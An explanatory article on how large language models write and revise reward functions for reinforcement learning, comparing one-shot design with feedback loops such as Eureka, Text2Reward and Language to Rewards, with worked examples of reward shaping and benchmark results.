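# Reward design with large language models: writing the reward once or revising it from training results

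## How a language model writes a reward function and what training reports back

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The reward function is the program that computes this number. Researchers have mostly written reward functions by hand, in a slow cycle of guessing, training and correcting. Since about 2023 they have used large language models, which are trained on text and can write code, for part of this work.

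A language model can write the reward function once, before training, from a description of the task. It can also write a first version, receive a report on how agents trained on that version behave, and revise it, repeating this if needed. Researchers disagree about how much revision helps and when it does harm.

### Agents, policies and training runs

In one task from Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated manipulation tasks, a robot arm has to press a button. At each moment the simulator supplies the state, such as the positions of the hand and the button. The agent picks an action, here a small movement of the arm, and the simulator works out what happens next. One such exchange is an environment step, the usual unit for measuring the amount of training. An episode is one attempt at the task. If an episode lasts 500 steps, a training run of one million environment steps gives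 the agent 2,000 attempts.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected total R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where Rₜ is the reward on step t. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, later rewards count for less. Many of the experiments in this field use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly tries out the current policy, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

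The untrained policy starts from random values, episodes start from varying positions, and the agent explores partly at random. A number called the seed fixes all of this for a given run. Two runs with the same reward function but different seeds can produce quite different policies, so researchers average results over several seeds. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds for most of their main experiments in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*.

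### The reward and the task score

The reward used to train a policy can differ from the measure the designer uses to judge it. Suppose a robot should pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. A useful training reward might add up separate terms for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it, but the designer judges the finished policy by how often it completes the two-second hold. If it succeeds in eight out of ten test episodes, its task score is 0.8. This example comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark paper from researchers at Anthropic, its fellows program and the University of Edinburgh that rebuilds fourteen published methods in a common framework.

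Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, drew this distinction and called the task score "fitness". In one experiment, an agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

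The obvious reward function, which gave a positive reward when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one also depended on thirst: it gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and positive values when it had just eaten. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they made drinking so valuable that the agent ate too rarely. A good training reward can therefore depend on things the designer does not care about, and the right values are hard to guess.

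Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward function as the one that yields the highest expected fitness once an agent has learned from it. Later work writes this *reward design problem* as a formula:

R* = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

Here R is a candidate reward function, A is the learning procedure that trains a policy on R, F is the task score of that policy, and E is the average over chance. Nobody can determine F(A(R)) from the code of R alone, so evaluating a reward function normally requires a training run. Because the score also depends on A, a reward function is only good or bad for a particular learner with a particular budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a modest learner on Meta-World, PPO at its default settings, because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward and so hides the differences between rewards.

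Automated search for R predates language models. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate on a coarse grid, and later researchers evolved small reward programs or tuned the weights of terms that a person had chosen. The flexible methods needed many training runs, while those that needed fewer either confined the search to a family of rewards fixed in advance or required access to the agent's optimisation process.

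### Sparse rewards, shaping and a guarantee that usually does not apply

The task score is often too sparse to train on directly. In DoorKey, one of the grid worlds that Wang and colleagues use, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and the environment gives a reward only at the goal. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the goal within a practical amount of training, which would leave it with no reward to learn from.

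The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress toward the goal. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) compare this to training a dog to fetch slippers by first rewarding it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Shaping can also go wrong. In Parr's example, a robot footballer earns a bonus each time it touches the ball. The accumulated bonuses can outweigh the reward for scoring, so the robot stays next to the ball and touches it repeatedly.

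Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, considers a bicycle that should travel through a row of positions to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earns 100, with no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so going forward and back again earns a net 1, and repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes, reported in 1998 that their simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because they had rewarded it for driving towards the goal and not punished it for driving away.

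The cure is to assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to base the bonus on the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. (By convention F here stands for the added reward, not for the task score.) Give the bicycle's positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now costs 4, since it gives up the 3 points of potential as well as the usual 1. A round trip therefore costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

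Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best. The bonus lowers the expected future reward from every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep their order. A badly chosen potential can still slow learning. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy, unless one assumes something further about the environment.

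Reward functions written by language models rarely come with this guarantee, and Wang and colleagues say that theirs do not. Nothing restricts the generated code to the potential-based form, and it may include terms such as a penalty for standing still. A one-time bonus for picking up the key cannot accumulate as the footballer's did, but it can still change which route the agent prefers. A bonus on every step is worse because it can make a long episode worth more than a finished one. In many of the robot experiments, the guarantee does not apply at all, because the language model writes the entire reward function instead of adding to an existing one. Without a proof, researchers test the reward by training a policy on it and seeing what the policy does.

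### The loop, step by step

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* breaks this testing and rewriting into five stages and illustrates them with an actual run on the button-press task. The run follows Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known system of this kind.

**Generation.** The language model receives a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code. It does not see the benchmark's own hand-written reward, called the reference reward. The model then writes a Python function that computes a reward from quantities in the simulator. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compiling a verbal description into an executable reward. In the button-press run, the model wrote eight such functions. Their components included terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying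 centred on it.

Before training, an automatic check tests whether the code runs. In the main experiments of *A Bird's-Eye View*, the code must define a function of the right form, avoid forbidden commands, and return finite numbers for one environment step within 60 seconds. All eight button-press functions passed.

Some methods also try to judge a reward function's quality at this stage. CARD, one of the fourteen, keeps recordings of earlier episodes and rejects a new reward function if it does not rank the successful episodes above the failures. Such screening may catch little, at least when a strong language model writes the reward function. During development, *A Bird's-Eye View* tested whether each candidate gave more reward to an expert demonstration than to random behaviour, but dropped the test after it rejected none of roughly 600 candidates.

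Each surviving candidate gets its own training run. Here, PPO trained eight policies for one million environment steps each. In the paper's main comparison, most methods go through five rounds of eight candidates, so one search on a Meta-World task takes 40 training runs and 40 million steps.

On Meta-World, the task score is the share of test episodes in which the simulator registers success at least once. Of the eight policies, the one trained with candidate A scored highest, at 89%, and the one trained with candidate H scored lowest, at 0%. The same language model wrote both reward functions for the same task, and both passed the same check.

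Some methods have no task score and instead ask a person, or a vision-language model shown images from the episode, to judge the behaviour.

Eureka keeps the highest-scoring candidate, A, and discards the other seven. The language model then receives A's code and a summary of how the values of its components changed during training, and rewrites A as A′. The cycle then repeats. The description of the run doesn't include a score for A′, so the example shows how widely first drafts vary but not what the rewriting achieved.

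The summary matters because a score alone is little help in deciding what to change. A policy with 0% success may never have got near the button, or it may have hovered over it without pressing. The component values help to separate these cases. In the first, the reaching term stays low throughout training, and in the second, it climbs while the pressing term does not. *A Bird's-Eye View* implements twelve methods with a training feedback loop, and half of them return this combination of score and component statistics to the language model. Others add example episodes or a written critique, or return these instead. A critique might note that the robot lifts the cube to the right height but drops it at once.

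### From one-shot to closed-loop

Reward design practices range from writing the reward once to revising it, with several in between. They differ in how much information from training the language model receives, and how early.

In one-shot design, the language model writes a reward function from the task description, a policy trains on it, and the function is not revised afterwards. The model usually does get to repair faulty code. Wang and colleagues allow up to three retries if a function fails to run, with the error message as feedback. Text2Reward does the same until the code runs, according to the survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A reward function that has only been through code repair still counts as one-shot, because an error message contains no information about what an agent learns from the function.

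In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N reward functions independently, and the designer trains a policy with each and keeps the function whose policy scores highest. This is the practice most easily confused with revision, but the designer uses the training results only to choose among the functions and never returns them to the language model. Best-of-N is therefore not closed-loop design. It is not one-shot design either, because it can require as many training runs as a full revision loop.

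Drawing several drafts can help a great deal even without revision. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average candidate fails and that finding a good one takes several runs. Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in five trains a good policy. With eight independent drafts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

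Revision takes place between training runs, as in the button-press example. Wang and colleagues describe how it differs from the other methods in terms of probability distributions. A one-shot reward is a draw from P(R | D), the distribution of reward functions that the language model produces given the task description D. Best-of-N draws from this distribution N times. Revision draws from P(R | D, R_k, d_k), where R_k is the previous reward function and d_k is the diagnosis from training it. An informative diagnosis should make a good reward more likely, but a misleading one can make it less likely, which cannot happen with independent drafts.

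Revising a reward does not always require full-length training runs. In the grid worlds, Wang and colleagues train for 500 episodes before each revision, which they call a probe run, and allow up to three revisions. The final policy then trains for 3,000 episodes. The procedure uses at most 4,500 episodes, 50% more than the one-shot version, and stops early if a probe run reaches the target success rate. The feedback can also come from a person. In the interactive version of Text2Reward, users watch the trained policy and describe in ordinary language what it does wrong.

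Many closed-loop systems include a best-of-N step in every round, as Eureka does when it keeps A and drops seven others. If such a system beats a single one-shot reward, the gain may come from revision or just from having more candidates to choose from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* separates these two effects by fixing the total number of candidates and varying how many the language model writes per round. With 16 candidates in total, one round of 16 is pure best-of-N, 16 rounds of one is pure revision, and two rounds of eight is in between.

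In the most extreme case, the reward function changes during training. According to *A Bird's-Eye View*, LaRes maintains a population of reward functions, each with its own agent. The agents share a store of experience, and the system recomputes the rewards in it under every reward function so that each agent can learn from all of it. At intervals, the language model rewrites the less successful functions using the best one as an example. Their agents then continue from a copy of the best agent, which saves environment steps because they do not have to start over after each revision.

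It also means that an agent must keep learning under a reward different from the one that formed its current policy. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), which otherwise favours adapting rewards in response to behaviour, cautions that frequent changes may destabilise learning and would need careful scheduling. Some methods compromise with a warm start, in which each new training run begins from the best policy found so far but the reward function stays fixed during the run.

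## The case for writing the reward once

A designer who writes the reward once avoids these scheduling problems, because the agent learns under the same reward throughout training. This approach also takes less computing time. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) needed between half an hour and ten hours to train one policy, depending on the task, on servers with a single graphics card. One-shot design needs one such training run, while a search with 40 runs would take 20 to 400 hours at the same rate.

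One-shot design also works without a task score. Many tasks outside benchmarks have none, and a program that recognises a good back flip may be as hard to write as the reward itself. Xie and colleagues trained simulated robots to do flips and wave a leg. No expert-written rewards existed for these tasks, so they watched 100 recordings of each trained policy and counted the successes. That is manageable for a final test of six policies, but much less so when a search has to rank eight new ones in every round.

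When the reward is written once, people can read and approve the final code before training starts. In a revision loop, someone would have to approve every new version or accept versions that nobody has read.

Writing the reward once also keeps the task score as an independent test of the result, because the score plays no part in the writing. This matters when the score has a flaw, such as a success test that a robot can pass by knocking an object into place. A loop that keeps whatever raises the score may settle on rewards that exploit the flaw, whereas a one-shot reward cannot have been fitted to it. The one-shot reward can still contain errors of its own, which the agent may exploit.

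### Language to Rewards

Researchers first put this into practice in 2023 with two systems that both used GPT-4. That model is now outdated, but later work still builds on the systems' techniques.

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) noticed that GPT-4 could describe a complex movement in words but often failed to turn it directly into a reward, so they split the work between two prompts. The first, the Motion Descriptor, contains the user's command and a template for the type of robot. The template for a four-legged robot has blanks for details such as the tilt and height of the torso and the position of each foot. The prompt also includes basic facts, such as that the robot's torso is about 0.3 metres high when it stands on four feet and 0.65 metres when it stands upright on two. The language model fills in the blanks that the command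 requires.

The second prompt, the Reward Coder, turns this description into calls to a small set of functions that Yu and colleagues had written in advance. Together the calls define a reward of the form

R = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the gap between some quantity and its target, n converts the gap into a penalty that is never negative, and wᵢ is the weight of that penalty. If the robot's height is h and the target is ψ, the gap is h − ψ, and the penalty disappears when the height is exactly right. The language model chooses the targets and can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. Yu and colleagues chose the default weights themselves. For the command "Turn on the faucet", one of the generated rewards had just two terms, one for the distance between the palm and the faucet handle and one for how far the faucet was open.

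The system uses a planner instead of training a policy. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that should score well under the reward, carries out the first one, and plans again from the new state. The user sees the resulting behaviour at once and may type a correction, which changes the reward. Yu and colleagues taught the four-legged robot to moonwalk in four instructions, the last of which told it to walk backward while its feet swing as if it were going forward. Language to Rewards is therefore one-shot only when the user stops after the first command.

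In the main evaluation, the language model wrote ten rewards for each of 17 tasks, and the planner ran each reward 50 times. Yu and colleagues report that the system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for an earlier approach in which the language model combines ready-made movements. The motion description mattered a good deal, because without it the rewards for opening a drawer often included a term for the drawer being open but left out the one that brings the hand to the handle.

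This reliability comes partly from restricting what the language model can write, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge has drawbacks. The predefined terms can't express a reward that changes over time, every new type of robot needs its own template, and some goals, such as walking gracefully, are hard to put into words.

### Text2Reward

Text2Reward removes the predefined terms and has the language model write the whole reward function. The prompt contains a one-sentence instruction and a compact description of the environment written as Python classes, which list, for example, the position of the gripper and a function that checks whether it is holding an object. The prompt also lists the usual parts of a manipulation reward, such as the distance from the gripper to the object and a penalty for large actions, and some useful mathematical functions. Unlike the zero-shot version, the few-shot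 version includes a verified reward function for a different task, which a program selects because its instruction is the most similar to the new one. Code repair lowered the error rate from 10% to almost zero.

Xie and colleagues tested the rewards on ten tasks from Meta-World and seven from ManiSkill2, another collection of simulated manipulation tasks. On 13 of these 17 tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards, which were written without any feedback from training, matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards in success rate and learning speed. If anything, the comparison favoured the experts, because the training settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. In the six locomotion tasks, success rates ranged from 94% to 100%, though the researchers judged success themselves. Neither version's first attempts could reliably solve the task of stacking one cube on another.

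Xie and colleagues also tried rewards in the style of Language to Rewards, with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in place of the planner. These worked on only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks. Some failed because a single point cannot describe an object such as a chair. They also found that agents struggle with rewards that do not guide them through the intermediate steps, even when a well-designed planner can succeed with such rewards.

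The examples usually helped, and the code for lifting a cube shows why. Without an example, GPT-4 added up terms for approaching, grasping and lifting the cube, all of them active from the start. With an example, it wrote the reward in stages:

- up to 1 for approaching the cube, calculated as 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance to the cube
- another 1 for grasping it
- up to 1 for raising it towards the target height, but only while the gripper holds it
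- 5 in place of all these once the cube is high enough and the robot is still

The numbers probably came from an example as well. The expert reward for Pick Cube, a closely related task, also gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp. The generated reward for Pick Cube gives 2.25 and 0.25, the same values as the expert reward for Lift Cube. Xie and colleagues cite the different weights in Pick Cube as a sign that language models can tune such numbers, but copying seems a simpler explanation. If the model did copy them, some of the quality of these first attempts came from the experts' own tuning.

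An unsuitable example can also make the reward worse. In the faucet task, the reward written with an example gives credit for turning the handle only while the gripper grasps it. The reward written without one also gives credit when the robot pushes the handle with one side of the gripper, which is easier to learn. For opening a door, the reward written with an example left out the term for the door's change in position. Xie and colleagues attribute such cases to the quality and relevance of the retrieved example.

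### Measuring progress

More recent work tries to improve the first attempt by giving the language model an easier job. Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, have it write only a progress function, which returns a number for each stage of the task. When two robot hands have to swing a cup, for example, one number can track the grip on the handles and another the rotation of the cup. A fixed procedure sorts these values into bins and counts how often the agent has visited each bin. The agent then receives

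R + λ/√c

where R is the environment's own reward for success, c is the number of visits to the current bin, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Unfamiliar stages of the task pay more than familiar ones, so the agent keeps exploring, and the language model doesn't have to guess how much each term should weigh.

ProgressCounts achieved an average success rate of 0.59 on Bi-DexHands, a set of 20 tasks for two robot hands. This was 4% better than Eureka, and it took four training runs per task instead of Eureka's 80. Rewarding the agent directly for progress, without the counts, gave a success rate of only 0.45.

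ProgressCounts picks the best of four candidates by success rate and doesn't revise any of them. This requires a task score and several training runs, so its results cannot support the arguments that writing the reward once avoids those two requirements. They do suggest that giving the language model a narrower task can replace a lot of searching.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, come closer to strict one-shot design. In a single interaction, GPT-4o divides the task into subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object", writes a test for which of them the robot is in, and writes a progress function Φ. This function should return the number of completed subtasks plus the fraction completed of the current one. The reward is

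γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus for success

The first part is potential-based shaping, so the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell applies. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the agent a reward of Φ itself at every step. The agent's total reward kept rising, but its success rate rose and then fell.

Their method neither revises the reward function nor selects among several, but it needs an environment that can detect success to give the bonus. It succeeded almost every time on two difficult tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, while the competing methods stayed below 15%. One of these was Text2Reward, for which Zhang and colleagues generated a new reward function for each of the two tasks. They averaged results over five seeds, but this reduces only the effect of chance in training, not in generating the function, so a poor draft could explain part of the gap to Text2Reward.

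### Reading the reward before training

The argument that people can review reward code beforehand assumes that they will notice its faults. Xie and colleagues describe their reward code as highly interpretable but did not test whether people can find faults in it. In their experiments with human feedback, the person giving feedback saw recordings and learning curves but not the code.

A progress function that Zhang and colleagues print in full gives some idea of what a careful reader could find. GPT-4o wrote it for a task in which the robot picks up an object and moves it to a goal. It has an error in every stage:

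- While the hand approaches the object, the function should compare the present distance with the distance at the start. It uses the hand's present position for both, so progress stays at 0 until the object moves.
- In the grasping stage, it measures the height of the hand and not of the object, so an empty hand makes progress by rising.
- On the way to the goal, it divides the remaining distance by the distance the object has already moved. If the object has moved 1 centimetre and has 20 to go, progress in this stage is 1 − 20 = −19, and the total drops to −17 just as the robot lifts the object.
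- At the goal, the total is 1, although it is normally above 2 shortly before.

A reader can find all four errors in the code without a training run. Zhang and colleagues present the function as a sample of the model's output and do not mention the errors. The potential-based form limits the damage to slower learning. Used as an ordinary reward, the same function would heavily penalise the robot for picking the object up. The example shows that review before training can find real faults, but also that people may publish a reward without noticing them.

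Reviewers also cannot tell from the code how well an agent will learn from the reward terms, though they can check whether the terms match the designer's intention.

### How much first attempts vary

The main objection to writing the reward once is that generated rewards vary widely in quality and the designer gets only one. The eight button-press drafts in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* are one example. On a larger version of DoorKey, Wang and colleagues found that success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between different generated rewards, but only 0.3 points between training runs on the same reward. A standard deviation of 47.5 is close to the maximum for a percentage, which means that most rewards either worked or failed almost completely.

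A poor first attempt can also be worse than none. When Wang and colleagues tested agents in a small grid world with lava, the agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with only the environment's own reward and 38.2% with a one-shot reward added, although both figures varied a lot between runs. The problems they found in the faulty rewards were mostly that repeated bonuses added up to outweigh the reward for finishing the task, or that the code relied on a wrong interpretation of the environment's variables.

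Defenders of one-shot design can reply that these rewards came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with a fairly basic prompt, and that stronger models and fuller prompts should produce fewer bad drafts. Some evidence supports the point about prompts. The motion descriptions in Language to Rewards made its first attempts more dependable. Sarukkai and colleagues normally gave the language model three short functions for measuring distances and rotations. When they removed these functions, success on one catching task fell from 0.76 to zero because the model had mixed the object's velocity into its measure of progress, though two other tasks hardly changed. Wang and colleagues found that revision no longer brought a statistically reliable gain once the first prompt fully described the environment and warned of common mistakes. This weakens the case for revision but does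 not directly show that the drafts had become more alike.

There is less evidence on stronger models. In 2023, Xie and colleagues suggested that the next version of the language model might write staged rewards without an example, but this was only a prediction. The uneven button-press drafts come from a later paper, published in 2026.

Fuller prompts also take work. Someone has to write the template for each robot or the expert rewards used as examples, although Sarukkai and colleagues say that a small library of helper functions takes only minutes to write and can be reused for many tasks. The warnings are harder to produce. Wang and colleagues derived theirs from an audit of one-shot rewards, including ones that had failed, so a well-informed first attempt may still depend on earlier trial and error.

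## The case for revising the reward from a task score

A designer can show a language model how earlier rewards failed and ask for a better one. Human experts already work in much the same way. Ma and colleagues, who developed Eureka, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their final rewards are suboptimal. Eureka automates this cycle and uses a task score to judge each attempt.

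### Why the author cannot know in advance

The formula for the reward design problem implies that a reward is good or bad only for a particular learner. Ma and colleagues use this to justify feedback from training. Even with the same algorithm, a reward can give very different results when a setting such as the learning rate changes, so someone who understands the task perfectly may still not know before training how the learner will respond to the reward.

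Ma and colleagues take this point from earlier research and did not test it by varying the algorithm; their main experiments all use PPO. Some of their results fit the argument, though. When they computed the generated and expert-written rewards on the same training data, most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards and still trained better policies. One generated reward for opening a cabinet had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's reward and far outperformed it. A reviewer who used the expert's code as a guide might well have rejected the generated one.

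Training results can also expose a mistake in the task description. Two of the door tasks in Bi-DexHands have official descriptions that contradict their names and, apparently, their success tests. DoorCloseInward is described as opening a closed door, and DoorOpenInward as closing an open one. A language model that followed these descriptions could reward the wrong movement, and nothing in the prompt would show which movement was correct. If the score itself is right, a success rate of zero after training would at least show that something was wrong.

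### How Eureka searches

Eureka gives a language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) the task description and the environment source code that computes the agent's observations. This code shows which variables are available, such as the positions of the fingertips. The prompt contains no example rewards or template. The model has to write a Python function that returns the total reward and the value of each component, because the feedback uses the component values separately.

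The search follows the same loop as the button-press example, except that GPT-4 writes 16 functions per round instead of eight. Along with the winning function, GPT-4 receives a summary of training called the reward reflection. Writing 16 functions at a time helps deal with faulty code. If half of all drafts crashed, the chance that all 16 would crash would be about 1 in 65,000. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 functions ran.

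A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, which means up to 400 training runs per task. The restarts matter because each search follows a single path. Each round builds on the previous round's winner, even if an earlier one scored higher, and the prompt contains only that winner and its reflection, so GPT-4 has no record of earlier attempts. Eureka separately stores the best reward found so far and returns it at the end, so a bad round can misdirect the search but cannot make the final reward worse.

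### Reading the reflection

Besides the component values and the task score at regular points during training, the reflection gives the length of the episodes and the maximum, mean and minimum of each quantity. The prompt then offers some advice on how to read these numbers:

- If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole function.
- If a component hardly changes during training, the agent is unable to optimise it in its present form. Change its scale, rewrite it or remove it.
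- If one component is much larger than the others, bring it into a similar range.

GPT-4 has to go through the components in this way before it writes any code.

GPT-4 applied this advice in a search for a reward that would make a humanoid robot run as fast as possible. The reward had one term for speed and one for keeping the torso high. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the posture term stayed close to 3.3. The task score, which measures speed, would not have shown that one term was about 60 times as large as the other. GPT-4 wrote that the posture term had little effect. It changed the speed term from exp(v), where v is the forward speed, to exp(v/5), which reduces a value of 204 to about 3. It also rescaled the posture term and added a penalty for using a lot of energy. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

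Ma and colleagues also print a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, marked with three changes that GPT-4 made during the search:

- **A changed temperature.** The rotation term was exp(−20m), where m is 0 when the object has the target orientation and grows as it turns away. GPT-4 replaced the 20, which it calls a temperature, with 30. At m = 0.05 the term drops from 0.37 to 0.22, so the agent must get closer to the target to earn the same reward.
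- **A changed functional form.** The first version added the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip directly to the reward. The agent therefore earned more by keeping its fingers away from the object. The new version uses exp(−10d), which is highest when a finger is at the object.
- **An added penalty.** When the object's rotation speed ω is above 0.5, the reward loses 0.2 · exp(−5(ω − 0.5)).

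The second change corrects an error that a careful reader could also have found before training. The third introduces a new error. The minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty largest just above the threshold and smaller as speed increases. The penalty falls to 8% of its maximum at a speed of 1 and is almost zero at 2, so the fastest rotations are barely penalized.

The same formula appears in a full example for another robot hand, where GPT-4 describes it as a penalty for large rotation speeds. The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after the change, but the intended effect can hardly be the reason. Each candidate gets only one training run during the search, and Eureka picks the best of 16, so a rise of this size could be partly luck. Ma and colleagues do not mention the problem. Defenders of revision can point out that the loop found a better-scoring reward even though GPT-4 had misunderstood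 part of the code. But the example also means that the language model's explanation of a successful edit is not good evidence of why the edit worked.

### What Eureka achieved

In 2023, Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the Isaac Gym simulator, including the humanoid above, and the other 20 were two-handed tasks from Bi-DexHands. They report that Eureka outperformed the expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because in their detailed results, Eureka matched or outperformed the expert-written rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the two-handed ones, which is 24 out of 29, or 83%.

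They also report a mean normalised improvement of 52%. The normalised score for a task is

(M − S) / |H − S|

where M is the task score achieved with the generated reward, H is the score with the expert-written reward, and S is the score when the agent trains on the task score itself. An expert-written reward that beats S therefore gets 1. The measure becomes unstable when H is close to S, as it is for the cabinet task, where the negatively correlated reward scored 11.98. For the average, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3.

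Eureka also helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen for many cycles in a row, which Ma and colleagues say manual reward design had not achieved. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The result depended on this two-stage training as well as on the reward, since a policy trained on the spin from the beginning could not complete a single cycle.

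The search finds rewards good enough to beat an expert's, but they might all have been lucky first drafts. Ma and colleagues present some evidence that revision itself helps. The best score so far rose from round to round and eventually passed the experts' scores, although it tends to rise as candidates accumulate even without revision. They also found that two rounds of Eureka, with revision, did better than 32 first drafts.

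In another experiment, Eureka started from the expert-written reward instead of a draft by GPT-4. On the selected tasks, the resulting rewards beat both the expert's reward and those from the normal version of Eureka. For pouring water from a kettle, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. If so, a first draft may only need to identify the right variables, and training results can then guide how to combine them.

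In the reflection experiment, Ma and colleagues tested the content of the feedback by removing the component values and giving GPT-4 only the task score at intervals during training. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops on robots with more complex states and movements. The researchers averaged over the separate searches instead of taking the best one because the average better reflects how the language model usually behaves. The rest of the search stayed the same, so the drop is fairly direct evidence that GPT-4 used the component values to write better revisions.

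### Limits of the design

These experiments use the same task score to select rewards and to evaluate them. Ma and colleagues train with the final reward five more times before reporting a result, which protects against a reward that was selected because of one lucky run. But if the task score is flawed, a reward that scored well during the search because of the flaw will probably do so again in the new runs.

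The figures also show each policy at its best. Ma and colleagues test the policy at ten checkpoints in every training run, take the highest score, and average these scores over the five runs. If a policy learns the task and then gets worse, the decline does not affect the result. They score the expert-written rewards the same way, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but the scores may be higher than a user would get from the policy at the end of training. Outside the reflection experiment, the results also come from the best of the five searches.

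The expert-written rewards had no such search behind them, or at least no recorded one, but the PPO settings had been tuned to make those rewards work well. It is hard to say how far the two advantages cancel out.

### Revising a single reward

*Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), published about a month before Eureka, describes a system that revises rewards without a best-of-N step in each round. GPT-4 writes one reward, and the researchers train one policy with it, test the policy in 100 episodes and send GPT-4 a report. If the success rate is below 95%, GPT-4 revises the reward, up to five times.

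The report begins with an overall verdict of "good" or "bad". It then covers whether training converged, how long episodes lasted and how often the policy succeeded. It gives measurements of the behaviour, such as the robot's average speed in each direction, instead of listing the reward's components as Eureka does. GPT-4 also receives the feedback from earlier rounds.

For a four-legged robot that should run straight ahead, the first reward put too much weight on balance. The robot stayed upright but ran slowly, and only 10% of the episodes succeeded. GPT-4 increased the weight on forward speed, changed the penalty for drifting sideways and added a penalty for large actions. The success rate rose to 90%, but the movements were still too aggressive. A second revision increased the penalties for large actions and drifting, and the success rate reached 98%.

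The results for all nine tasks were:

| Task | First reward | Final reward | Expert-written reward | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: catch a ball | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Robot arm: balance a ball | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0 |
| Robot arm: push a ball into a hole | 0% | 93% | 95% | 5 |
| Four-legged robot: keep to a given velocity | 0% | 96% | 92% | 3 |
| Four-legged robot: run | 10% | 98% | 95% | 2 |
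| Four-legged robot: walk to a target | 0% | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| Quadcopter: hover | 0% | 98% | 92% | 2 |
| Quadcopter: fly through wind | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadcopter: keep to a given velocity | 0% | 99% | 91% | 3 |

The first rewards either worked perfectly or failed almost completely, much like the one-shot rewards that Wang and colleagues tested in DoorKey. Revision fixed all seven failures, with at most six training runs per task. Song and colleagues say the final rewards match or beat the expert-written ones on every task, but the reward for pushing the ball fell slightly short.

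They did not check whether fresh drafts would have worked as well as revisions. The feedback also contained new information about the goal. The first prompt for the running task describes the goal as running as fast as possible, but the success test requires a speed of at least 2 metres per second after a short acceleration phase. Only the feedback to GPT-4 mentioned a minimum speed. Stating the success test at the start might therefore have produced part of the improvement without extra training.

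### Searching a tree of rewards

Eureka discards 15 of its 16 candidates in each round. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, argue that this wastes information and can trap the search near a mediocre reward that small edits don't improve. Some discarded rewards may contain a useful component or lead to a good reward after another revision. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested several published methods and found that extra rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because the language models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms and rarely changed the structure of the reward.

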